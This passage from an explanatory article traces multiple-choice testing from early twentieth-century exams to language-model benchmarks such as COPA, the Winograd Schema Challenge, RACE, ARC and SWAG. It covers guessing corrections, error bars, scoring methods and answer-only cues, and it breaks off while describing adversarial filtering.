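# Multiple-choice questions as a test of language models, from commonsense tests to leaderboards

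## How a multiple-choice test works and what its score means

A multiple-choice benchmark tests a language model with a set of questions, each with a fixed list of possible answers. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Part of any multiple-choice score comes from guessing, so an accuracy of 70% does not mean that the model knew 70% of the answers. Researchers borrowed the format from school and university exams, at first for small tests of vocabulary and common sense, and later for the headline scores companies used to compare their largest models. By late 2026 the leading indexes of model ability had largely switched to other kinds of test.

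### The parts of a question

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025), a paper on the format's faults, uses a school science question as its example: "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" The four possible answers are fuel (A), energy (B), matter (C) and electricity (D). Test writers call the question the stem and the possible answers the options. Energy is the gold answer, the option that the test writers mark as correct. The other three are distractors, which are deliberately wrong but plausible enough to mislead someone who only half understands the subject. Electricity is probably the best distractor, because it is itself a form of energy and a pupil who has often heard it mentioned alongside heat and light may choose it.

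The distractors, or wrong options, can by themselves make a question hard or trivial. If they are plainly unrelated to the question, almost anyone who can read it will answer correctly. A model's accuracy therefore describes how it did on particular questions with particular distractors, and two tests of the same school subject can differ a good deal in difficulty.

The same stem also works without options. The model then writes a free answer, and a person or program has to decide whether "energy", "types of energy" and "energy transfer" should all be marked correct. Two other common tasks look like multiple choice but differ in ways that matter for scoring. In one, the model gets a passage and marks the span of words that answers a question. The possible answers are limited to the words in the passage, and nobody wrote them to mislead. In the other, the model sorts text into classes that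 stay the same for every item, for instance by deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Balepur and colleagues leave both tasks out of their definition because a multiple-choice question needs its own options and distractors that can fool someone.

### Why exams adopted the format

Balepur and colleagues trace the format to 1914 and the Kansas Silent Reading Test of Frederick Kelly, who worked at a teachers' college in Emporia, Kansas. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, date the test's publication to 1915. Kelly had written his dissertation on the unreliability of teachers' marks, and he also wanted a test that took less time to give and score. In one question, children had to decide whether apples or oranges have the thinner peel and draw a line around the name of that fruit. In another, they chose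 among "red", "see" and "come" to fill a gap in a sentence about a girl with a flag. Two teachers could hardly disagree about whether a child had marked the right word.

The US Army brought multiple-choice testing to a large scale. When the country entered the First World War in 1917, a committee of psychologists under Robert Yerkes set out to test recruits' intelligence, and soon saw that the usual method of examining people one at a time would be too slow. The group test they produced, the Army Alpha, followed an unpublished one by Arthur Otis, then a graduate student at Stanford. Otis has a rival claim to inventing the multiple-choice question, and *Lessons From the Past*, a 1992 history by the US Office of Technology Assessment, mentions that he eventually got the credit for it. Most of the Army Alpha was multiple-choice, though some parts required a written answer, such as the sum of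 30 men and 7 men. Its organisers reported examining 1,726,966 men.

Historians disagree about how much the Army used the results, but schools adopted group testing quickly, and more than 3 million American pupils sat such tests in the school year 1922–23. Colleges' joint entrance exams consisted of essays, and in the 1920s member colleges complained that the marking was subjective. Carl Brigham, who had worked on the Army test, adapted it into the Scholastic Aptitude Test of 1926. According to Clauser and colleagues, the first version had 315 multiple-choice questions and a limit of 97 minutes, or about 18 seconds a question. It could therefore cover more material than any essay exam.

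People still marked the tests by hand. In 1931 Reynold Johnson, a high-school teacher in Michigan, found a way to score answer sheets by sensing the pencil marks, which conduct electricity. IBM later bought the method, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Reynold (Rey) B. Johnson*. Meanwhile, Benjamin Wood, a professor at Columbia, had written to several office-machine companies about automatic scoring, but only IBM showed real interest. The company hired Johnson at Wood's urging and announced the resulting machine, the IBM 805, in 1937, according to Columbia University's history of computing. E. F. Lindquist, who ran Iowa's school tests, later introduced the first optical scanner for scoring answer sheets.

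Multiple-choice tests were cheap to mark because marking required no judgement. The judgement went into writing the options, where a careless author could do lasting damage. The same trade-off applies when researchers test language models. A program can mark ten thousand answers in moments by comparing the letter the model chose with the correct one.

### What guessing is worth

Because the answers come from a closed list, someone who knows nothing will still get some of the questions right. The accuracy expected from random picking is called the chance level, which is 50% with two options, 25% with four and 10% with ten. If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/(number of options) over all the questions. For the 3,842 medical questions in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), it is 25.04%, so some of them must have fewer than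 four options.

Suppose now that a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest. With four options it gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second, so its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4.

On a test with four options per question, a model with k = 60% scores 70%, with 60 points from knowledge and 10 from luck. With ten options, luck would add only 4 points, and the score would be 64%. The model is the same in both cases, so comparing the two scores directly would wrongly suggest that it had become worse.

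Running the sum backwards gives the correction for chance:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

After the correction for guessing, 70% with four options and 64% with ten both become 60%. On this scale, random picking averages zero, a perfect score is 100%, and a model that does worse than chance scores below zero. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction question by question because its questions differ in their number of options. Exam boards use the same formula as a deduction for wrong answers. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, also uses this form, giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 1/(number of options − 1) for a wrong one. On 100 four-option questions, 70 right and 30 wrong answers give 70 − 30/3 = 60 points, which is again 60%. When students may leave a question blank, the deduction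 also affects whether a guess is worth making.

If every question has four options, correcting for guessing rescales the scores without changing the ranking of models. The correction is more useful for comparing scores across tests and for judging weak scores. For example, an accuracy of 40% on four-option questions sounds like nearly half, but it corrects to 20%.

Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks blindly "usually totally implausible" for people. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of the exam literature, notes that students often have partial knowledge and make an informed guess, and that some know the answer but mark the wrong box.

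Partial knowledge can make the corrected figure far too high. If a model reliably answers 40% of the questions correctly and can rule out two of the four options on the rest, it scores 40 + 30 = 70%, which corrects to 60%. The corrected figure can also be too low. If a model reliably answers 65% of the questions correctly and chooses a plausible wrong option on all the others, it scores 65%, which corrects to about 53%.

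Language models benefit from ruling options out, and *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) measures by how much. It combines the options of several questions, so that five four-option questions share a list of twenty, and has the model find each answer there. A model that recognises the right answer should do just as well with the longer list. A model that was picking the least implausible of four options must now also rule out options from the other questions. The paper's term for the resulting drop in accuracy is "elimination credit". The longer list also lowers the chance of blindly guessing a given answer from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20. The corrected score is therefore a fair way to put different tests on one scale but a rather poor estimate of how many answers a model can identify without ruling out others.

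### How much of a score is luck

Guessing is one kind of luck. Another is which questions happened to get into the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary stock of similar ones, and asks how far the accuracy would move with a different draw. The usual measure of that movement is the standard error. For questions marked simply right or wrong, with accuracy s on n questions, it is

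√(s(1 − s)/n).

For a score of 70% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 67% to 73%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. With only 100 questions, the standard error at 70% is 4.6 points. On a 100-question test with four options per question, a model guessing at random could plausibly score 33%.

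Correcting for chance spreads scores over a wider range and increases their error by the same factor. The figures below are for a 1,000-question test and a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest.

| Options per question | Chance level | Expected accuracy | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
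| 4 | 25% | 70% | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 20% | 68% | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 10% | 64% | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |

By this arithmetic, a two-option test needs 2.25 times as many questions as a ten-option test to measure the same knowledge as precisely. This holds only if the extra wrong options are plausible, since an option that nobody would pick doesn't reduce lucky guesses.

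People mostly use these scores to compare models, and the difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If two models each score around 70% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, and a lead of less than 4 points could easily be luck. Usually, though, both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same hard ones wrong. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which cancels much of the effect of this shared difficulty. If the correlation between the two models' marks is 0.5, the 4-point threshold in this example falls to about 2.8.

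The simple formula can also understate the error. It treats every question as an independent draw, but reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller recalculated the error for real models to account for this grouping. On RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from Chinese school exams, it grew only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. On DROP, where many questions share each passage and the model gives free answers, it roughly tripled. None of these formulas accounts for a wrong gold answer, which shifts the score without widening the error bar.

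### How a model gives its answer

A student can answer a multiple-choice question by ticking a box, but a language model works only with text. It processes text as tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

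Suppose a researcher gives a model the question about heat, light and sound, lists the four lettered options and ends with the word "Answer:". To use made-up numbers, the model might put 80% of the probability on B, the correct answer, 10% on D, 5% on A and 3% on C, with the last 2% spread over everything else. The researcher can take the most probable letter, B, and give the model the mark. Or the researcher can let the model write an answer, in which case it will produce B about four times in five and may lose the mark on a second run. Miller suggests awarding the probability of the correct answer, here 0.8 of a mark, which gives the average mark the model would get over many runs but takes only one run.

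The description so far applies to the letter format, in which the prompt shows every option with its label. In the older cloze format, the options never appear together, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each one ("fuel", "energy" and so on) after the question. The rules for this comparison took some years to work out. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares the two methods, which it calls label scoring and string scoring. As its title suggests, the choice between them can change the result.

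Probabilities help less when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the answer letter comes at the end of a long text that could have gone differently. Some models' probabilities are also not available to outsiders. In these cases the researcher has to take the answer from the text, and the result of a single run depends partly on chance because each token is sampled at random. Miller recommends running each question several times and averaging the scores. In his worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs per question, compared with one, cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Further runs can never remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

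## Vocabulary, commonsense and story questions, 1997 to 2016

Before language models could write usable answers, the programs that took multiple-choice tests mostly scored each option and picked the highest. The scores usually came from counts of which words occur together in a large body of text. Researchers used multiple choice to test how much a program understood without having to mark free answers by hand each time they changed it. At first they borrowed questions from exams for people, but from about 2011 they increasingly wrote their own.

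### Synonyms and analogies from English exams

In 1997 Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais tested a theory that readers learn much of a word's meaning from the words it appears with. They wrote a program that learned this way from an encyclopedia, and measured its vocabulary with 80 retired synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which foreign applicants to American universities take. In one question, the test taker chooses whether "imposed", "believed", "requested" or "correlated" is closest in meaning to "levied". Students had already answered these questions, so the researchers could compare the program's score with theirs.

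In *Mining the Web for Synonyms*, Turney describes how the program worked before proposing a rival to it. The method, latent semantic analysis, starts from a table with a row for each of 61,000 words and a column for each of 30,473 articles. Each cell shows how much the word features in the article. A mathematical procedure compresses every row to 300 numbers. Words from similar articles then have similar rows, even if they rarely appear in the same article. To answer the question, the program compares the row for "levied" with the row for each option. The similarity is 0.70 for "imposed" and at most 0.09 for the others.

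The program scored 64.4%, compared with 25% expected by chance and an average of 64.5% for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. Without the compression it scored 36.8%. Its total of 51.5 marks out of 80 included a quarter of a mark, the value of a blind guess, for each of six questions with words that the encyclopedia lacked.

Turney's own program was simpler and drew on far more text. It used AltaVista, an early web search engine, to count how many of the pages containing each option also had "levied" within ten words of it. About 1.1 million pages contained "imposed", and 2,299 of them had "levied" nearby, a rate more than 50 times that for "believed". Turney excluded pages with "not" near the words, because opposites such as "big" and "small" also tend to occur together. The program answered 59 of the 80 questions correctly, or 73.75%.

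Eighty questions are too few to rank programs precisely. *Combining Independent Modules to Solve Multiple-choice Synonym and Analogy Problems*, by Turney, Bigham and colleagues, gives a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 75% for latent semantic analysis. Its true accuracy could therefore differ by ten points from that of the students it tied with, and Turney's lead over the older program was not statistically significant. In 2003 the same group combined four programs, including versions of these two and one that looked words up in a thesaurus, and used 351 other synonym questions to set the weight of each. The combination scored 97.5%. The group called the TOEFL set "solved" because no later program could do significantly better on it, which makes it an early case of saturation.

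As a harder replacement, they proposed analogies from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. One question gives the pair mason and stone and asks which of five other pairs has the same relation: teacher and chalk, carpenter and wood, soldier and gun, photograph and camera, or book and word. The correct answer is carpenter and wood, because both pairs name a craftsman and his material. No reference book lists pairs of words by their relation, the way a thesaurus lists synonyms. The group collected 374 such questions from exam books and preparation websites. A combination of thirteen programs scored 45% on the 100 questions kept for testing, compared with 20% for random guessing.

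In *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*, Turney and Littman (2008) got 47% on the full set using only the best of those programs. For each pair of words, this program searched the web for 128 short phrases, such as "traffic in the street" and "street on traffic", and counted the pages containing each. These counts represented the relation between the two words. The program then picked the option whose counts were most similar to those of the original pair.

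Turney and Littman estimated the average student's score at 57%, but no group of students had taken these 374 questions. They converted the 2002 average for the whole verbal part of the SAT, assuming that analogies are about as hard as its other questions. One guidebook suggested that analogies are harder, which would make 57% too high. *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* reports 56.4% for a later method, about the same as this estimate.

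Turney and Littman also tried their program without the exam's distractors. They pooled the gold answers of 369 questions into one list of options, and the program's first choice was the gold answer only 8.4% of the time. Some of the choices marked wrong were good analogies. For barley and grain, the exam's answer was pine and tree, while the program ranked aluminium and metal first and beagle and dog second. An exam writer can check that only one of five options fits, but with a longer list or free answers, someone has to judge each reply, and sensible people may disagree. This is partly why Turney and Littman used exam questions, which gave them an objective way to study a subjective topic.

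Programs had solved a few analogy questions in the 1960s, but they relied on knowledge that programmers had entered by hand. One, Argus, could handle only the questions its programmer had anticipated. In *Analogy Perception Applied to Seven Tests of Word Comprehension*, Turney (2011) argued for returning to such tests with programs that learn from text, and ran one program on seven tests, including the TOEFL and SAT sets.

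### Everyday causes and effects

Programs could not be relied on to answer correctly whether a dropped hammer can break a toe, but exam boards have no reason to ask adults this, so researchers interested in common sense had to write their own questions. In 2011 Melissa Roemmele and colleagues did so with the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA). In an example from Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, a man broke his toe, and the program has to pick whether the cause was that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. Socks and feet are both associated with toes, so the program cannot find the answer by word association.

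COPA has 1,000 premises, each with two possible causes or two possible effects. Researchers could use 500 while developing a program and had to keep the other 500 for the test. The options are in random order, and guessing gets 50% right on average.

In *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) explain why they settled for two options. Someone who reads that a man lost his balance on a ladder will imagine how high up he was, what he was doing there and what happened next. The researchers wanted questions that required some of this imagination but that a computer could still mark. They also wanted laboratories to have a common measure. Earlier work on common sense had consisted mostly of hand-written logical theories, which their authors tested on a handful of problems.

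People score 99% on COPA, partly because of how its writers selected the questions. Two people disagreed on 26 of the original 1,000, and the writers replaced those with questions on which people agreed. The first program scored 58.8% by counting how often words from the premise occurred near words from each option in Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books. Using personal stories from blogs instead raised the score to 65.2% with about a million stories and 65.4% with more than ten million, a difference of one question in 500.

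Gordon and colleagues had offered COPA as a contest in 2012, but only one team finished, with scores of 61.8% and 63.4%. The organizers concluded that counting neighbouring words was not enough, and doubted that large collections of text could easily supply the knowledge needed. Language models, which learn mostly from text, later answered nearly all the questions correctly, although some early gains came from cues in the wording of the options.

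### Pronoun questions with a twin

*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, proposes an alternative to the Turing test. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. The researchers objected that free conversation lets a program hide behind jokes, small talk and changes of subject. They also called grading the test "problematic", because two judges may read the same transcript and reach different verdicts.

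The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed as a replacement for the Turing test, consists of questions about a pronoun, each with two options. One example gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. Each sentence is paired with another that differs in a word or two and has the opposite answer. In this example, replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, who used a sentence of this kind in 1972. In his example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocate it.

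The twin is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that assumes a pronoun refers to the subject of the sentence will choose the trophy both times and get exactly one of the twins right. A test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so the program will average 50%, no better than guessing. Word statistics should not help much either, because "big" and "small" appear in much the same contexts. Levesque and colleagues wanted questions that were "Google-proof", meaning that a simple search of a large body of text would not reveal the answer.

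Twin questions that differ by one word block one kind of shortcut, but not cues that involve the changed word itself. In one bad example from Levesque and colleagues, some women stop taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. In a milder case, a racing car speeds past a school bus, and a program can use the association between racing cars and "fast". Levesque and colleagues replaced the car with a delivery truck. They checked some doubtful questions against Google's page counts, though they warned that those counts are notoriously unreliable.So excluding such cues depended on the writers' judgement.

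Writing the questions was slow. The collection had just over 100 pairs, and Levesque and colleagues estimated one or two weeks of work for about 100 examples. WinoGrande later used the same idea on a much larger scale. Levesque and colleagues thought 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing, which is true for a program with a nearly perfect score. But the standard error for a program that guesses is about 7 points on a test of that length, so the test could not reliably separate a program at 60% from one at 70%.

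The paper states an expectation that people would score close to 100%, but gives no measured score. When David Bender tested people in 2015, they averaged about 92%. In *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, Rahman and Ng (2012) described an early program they had built for sentences of this type. It beat existing programs by nearly 18 points on Rahman and Ng's own collection. A competition followed in 2016. Its web page, also called *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, gives the best score as 58%, which was too low for a prize or a second round. The first-round questions had no twins, and some had more than two options, so the chance level was somewhat below 50%.

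### Children's stories

Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) used whole stories instead of single sentences in *MCTest*. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to write 660 short stories for young children. Each story has four questions with four options each, so there are 2,640 questions and random guessing would get about 25% of them right. In one story, a turtle called James goes to a grocery store, then orders 15 bags of fries at a restaurant and leaves without paying. The second question is what he pulled off the shelves at the store, and the options are pudding, fries, food and splinters.

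The stories are fiction so that a program has to find the answer in the story. If they were about real events, it might find the answer in Wikipedia without understanding the text. Apart from names, the writers could use only about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know, to limit the general knowledge a program would need.

Richardson and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions after considering other ways to test reading. Essays are hard to mark objectively. Some earlier tests asked the program to find the sentence in the text that best answered a question, but it is not always clear which sentence is best. In some contests at TREC, an American conference series on searching text, people had to grade the answers.

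Providing answer options also let writers ask harder questions. If a story describes Susan eating sweets on several occasions, a writer can ask for the total even though that number never appears in the text. Writers had to mark at least two of the four questions on each story as needing information from more than one sentence.

Bad distractors could still spoil a question. If a question asks for a dog's name and only one of the four options appears in the story, a program can choose that name without understanding the story. For the last 500 stories, software checked that the correct answer was either missing from the story or appeared in it with at least two of the distractors. Other workers then took the tests, and Richardson and colleagues excluded the few who scored below 80%. The remaining workers correctly answered 96.9% of the corrected questions for the 500 stories and 97.7% for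 the 160 written earlier.

They wrote a baseline that only matches words, to see how far a program could get without understanding. It combines the words of the question and one option, then slides a window of that many words along the story. At each position it adds up points for the matching words, giving more points to words that are rare in the story, and it keeps the highest total. It then subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance in the story between the question's words and the option's. It does this for all four options and picks the one with the highest score.

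This works well for the pudding question, because the grocery store, the pudding and the shelves all appear in one sentence of the story. Another question asks what James did after he ordered the fries. The correct answer, "went home without paying", is worded differently in the story, where he didn't pay and headed home. One of the distractors, "went to the grocery store", matches the story word for word.

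On the test questions, the baseline scored 66% for the 160 stories and 57% for the 500. Corrected for guessing, 57% becomes about 42%, so simple word matching helped a good deal. A more elaborate program, built to decide whether one statement follows from another, did worse, at 54%. Across all 500 stories, the baseline correctly answered 60% of the questions that the writers had labelled as needing one sentence and 56% of those labelled as needing several. The gap is small, and the labels may not have been a very good guide to how much reasoning a question took.

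### Right and wrong endings

Free answers are even harder to mark when the question is how a story ends, because a story can have many good endings. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) instead gave programs a choice of two. Their Story Cloze Test presents four sentences of a story and two possible fifth sentences. "Cloze" here means only filling a gap. In one example, Karen's new roommate at college asks her to a concert, Karen happily agrees and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is that the two become good friends, and the wrong one is that Karen hates her roommate.

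The researchers first collected about 50,000 everyday five-sentence stories from online workers. They then cut the last sentence from some of these stories and asked other workers to write one right ending and one wrong ending. To rule out absurd or unrelated endings, both had to involve a character from the story and be realistic when read alone. More workers then read the complete stories, and the researchers kept only those where the readers agreed that one ending made sense and the other did not.

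About 3,700 questions remained, and people answered essentially all of them correctly. The best of the first programs scored 58.5%, or 17% after correction for guessing, almost the same as the first result on COPA. The 50,000 stories gave programs many examples of right endings but no wrong ones. Wrong endings appeared only in the test questions, where the same worker had usually written both endings and knew which was meant to be wrong, so the two could differ in style as well as in sense. Within a year, researchers had shown that programs could often pick the right ending without reading the story.

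## Large question sets and the discovery of cues in the answers, 2015 to 2019

COPA, MCTest and the Story Cloze Test had between 1,000 and about 3,700 questions each. That was enough to test a program but too few to train a neural network, the type of program that was becoming dominant in the field. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, which researchers set by training it on examples. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers built larger multiple-choice sets, some with 100,000 questions or more. They took the questions from school exams or paid online workers to write them, and in some sets a language model wrote the distractors. Training on so many questions also let networks learn the habits of the people or language models that had written the answers.

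### Training a model to score options

For example, BERT, a language model that Google published in October 2018, was trained in two stages. Google's researchers first trained it on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, mainly by hiding words for it to fill in. They then adapted it to a particular test, a stage called fine-tuning. For a question with four options, they made four inputs, each with the question followed by one option (*BERT*, 2018). The network turned each input into a list of numbers, and a small set of new weights combined the list into a single score for that option.

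The four scores s₁ to s₄ then become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)).

Training adjusts the network to reduce −log p for the gold answer. Suppose the gold answer has a score of 2 and the distractors have scores of 1, 0 and 0. The probabilities are then about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The next adjustment raises the gold answer's score in proportion to the 39% by which its probability falls short of 100%. It lowers each distractor's score in proportion to that distractor's probability, so the most probable distractor's score falls the most.

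The probabilities depend only on the differences between the four scores, so the network learns whatever separates correct answers from wrong ones in the training questions. That may be a fact about physics or a tendency for wrong answers to contain the word "not".

### Questions from exams

School exams contain thousands of carefully written questions, but exam boards release few of them. In October 2015 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, opened a contest with 5,083 science questions for eighth-grade pupils, who are about 13. It had licensed the questions for the purpose. Teams got 2,500 for training. The other 2,583 formed the test, and the organisers mixed them with more than 18,000 artificial questions to stop anyone from answering by hand.

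The Allen AI Science Challenge drew 780 teams, and the winner scored 59.3%, according to Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*. Guessing would get 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia got 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, estimated that searching textbooks, quiz sites and Wikipedia could alone take his program to 55%. The other four points or so came from features of the questions unrelated to science, such as the length of the options and whether one of them was "none of the above".

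To test reading comprehension, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE*, a set of 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. They started with more than half a million questions from three public websites and removed duplicates, questions with pictures and any without exactly four options. One of the sites stored its answers as images, so they ran two text-recognition programs and kept only the answers on which both agreed.

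Teachers wrote the questions, and some of the distractors are very good. In one passage, set before postage stamps existed, a girl hands a letter back to the postman and tells him she cannot afford the postage. She later explains to a stranger that she had already learned the news from signs on the envelope. Pupils have to choose why she handed the letter back. One distractor is that she had no money, which is what she told the postman, but the gold answer is that she already knew what the letter said.

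The word-matching program from MCTest scored 32.2% on RACE, and the better of two neural networks scored 44.1%, compared with 24.9% for guessing. MCTest was too small for Lai and colleagues to train those networks on. Online workers scored 73.3% on a sample of RACE questions. The paper's figure of 94.5% for "ceiling" human performance is the share of sampled questions that the researchers judged to be clear and to have a correct answer, rather than a test score.

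A large exam set can still reward simple methods if most of its questions are easy for them. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, tried to prevent this with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC. They gathered 7,787 science questions from school tests for pupils of about 8 to 13 and ran two simple programs on all of them:

- A search program combined the question with each option, looked for the best-matching sentence in 280 gigabytes of web text, and picked the option with the strongest match.
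- A word-association program measured how much more often words from the question and the option occurred within ten words of each other than they would by chance, much as Turney's synonym program had done.

The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set. A question about what a barometer measures went into the Easy set because many web pages state that it measures air pressure. Another question asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it, and offers lustre, mass, weight and hardness as answers. It went into the Challenge set because no sentence in the web text gave the answer and "mineral" often occurs near "hardness".

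Clark and colleagues then tried seven other programs, including neural networks that did well on earlier tests. They scored 20% to 27% on the Challenge set, no better than guessing, while six of the seven scored between 50% and 63% on the Easy set. The low scores are weaker evidence of difficulty than they seem, because nearly all of these programs began with a similar search for relevant sentences and so tended to fail where the search program had failed. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) found in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* that the necessary text was often available, but simple searches returned irrelevant sentences. The Challenge questions were also not meant for older pupils than the Easy ones, since eighth-grade questions make up 41% of both sets. Researchers still use the Challenge set. For example, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B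 against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes it in English and in a machine translation into Italian.

The Allen Institute's own exam program, Aristo, scored well below 50% even on fourth-grade questions in 2014. Five years later it scored 91.6% on questions from New York's eighth-grade science exam, as Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) report in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*. Early versions relied on searching, word statistics and rules for reasoning over tables of facts. The 2019 version combined eight programs, and the two most important were built on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on much more text. The researchers fine-tuned both on RACE and then on science questions, including ARC's. For each option, Aristo also searched for relevant sentences and put them in front of the question.

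The test had only 119 questions, so the standard error is about 2.5 points. Aristo did similarly well on the exams of 2017 to 2019, which were not in the researchers' question sets, averaging 93.3%. It attempted only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and those questions make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam.

Some of Aristo's mistakes came from scoring each option separately. On a question about which object is most likely to float, it found some support for both a hard rubber ball and a table tennis ball, could not compare the two, and picked the rubber ball. Clark and colleagues also tried Aristo on simple puzzles without further training. It scored 94% on questions with "not" in them but only 6% on counting how many objects someone was holding, far below the 25% expected by chance, because it kept choosing "three".

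### Answers that gave themselves away

In 2017 Roy Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the endings of the Story Cloze Test, without the stories. The classifier used only features of style, such as an ending's length and its sequences of words and letters. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and the best of the first programs, which used the stories, had got 58.5%.

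In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found the same kind of fault in a much larger set, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Each item has two sentences, and a model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote the second sentences to fit these labels. A simple word-counting classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 67.0% of the time, according to *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018). Always giving the most common label would score 34.3%.

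Exam questions also contained such cues, but fewer of them. When Clark and colleagues retrained part of Aristo on the answer options alone, it scored 38% across their science questions, compared with 25% for guessing.

A choices-only test shows that cues exist, but not that a model relies on them when it also has the question. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, studied whether models do so on COPA, the test of everyday causes and effects. RoBERTa, trained and tested on the two options without the premise, scored 59.6%, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the reason was that very common words were unevenly distributed between right and wrong options. In 85 of the 500 training questions, only one option contained "the", and that option was wrong 61% of the time.

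Kavumba and colleagues then created Balanced COPA by writing a second premise for each training question that made the wrong option the right one. For example, one original premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, and the options are that the speaker bleached the shirt or patched it. The new premise is that the shirt no longer has a hole. Every option is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone doesn't indicate whether it is right.

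To see what difference this made, they split the original test questions into 190 that the choices-only model got right in all three training runs and 310 others. The table gives the accuracy of the full models, which were given both the premise and the options.

| Model | Training set | 190 questions with cues | 310 questions without |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% |
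| RoBERTa | original COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% |

BERT lost nine points on the questions with cues when it could no longer learn those cues in training, which suggests that it had been using them. It still scored above 50%, and about the same on both groups, so it had learned something about causes and effects too. RoBERTa lost much less on the questions with cues, and its overall score rose slightly, from 87.7% to 89.0%. According to the paper's abstract, RoBERTa does not appear to rely on cues. That is a little too generous, since the six-point gap between its scores on the two groups after ordinary training also disappeared. Balanced COPA has twice as many training questions, which may account for some of the improvement on the questions without cues.

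CommonsenseQA, which Alon Talmor and colleagues published in 2019, also used the correct answers to some questions as wrong options in others. They took three things with the same relation to a starting concept, such as three things found along a river, and had an online worker write a separate question with each as the answer. All three appeared as options in each question, along with two more wrong options. The set has 12,247 questions. BERT answered 56% correctly, compared with 89% for people and 20% for guessing.

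### Choosing distractors with a model

Writing a new premise for every question by hand is slow. Zellers and colleagues wanted more than 100,000 questions, so they had a language model write the distractors and a second program choose among them. The resulting set, SWAG, is about what happens next in a video. In one question, a woman sits down at a piano on a stage. The gold answer is that she nervously puts her fingers on the keys, and one distractor is that she is in the crowd, watching dancers.

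They called the method adversarial filtering. It works as follows:

1. Take two consecutive captions from a video and cut off the second one after its subject. The part removed is the gold answer.
2. Have a language model write 1,023 other endings, and make nine of them provisional distractors.
3. Divide all the questions at random, and train a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
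4. In the other 20%, find distractors that the classifier correctly scores below the real ending. For each question, replace two of these with unused endings that get higher scores.
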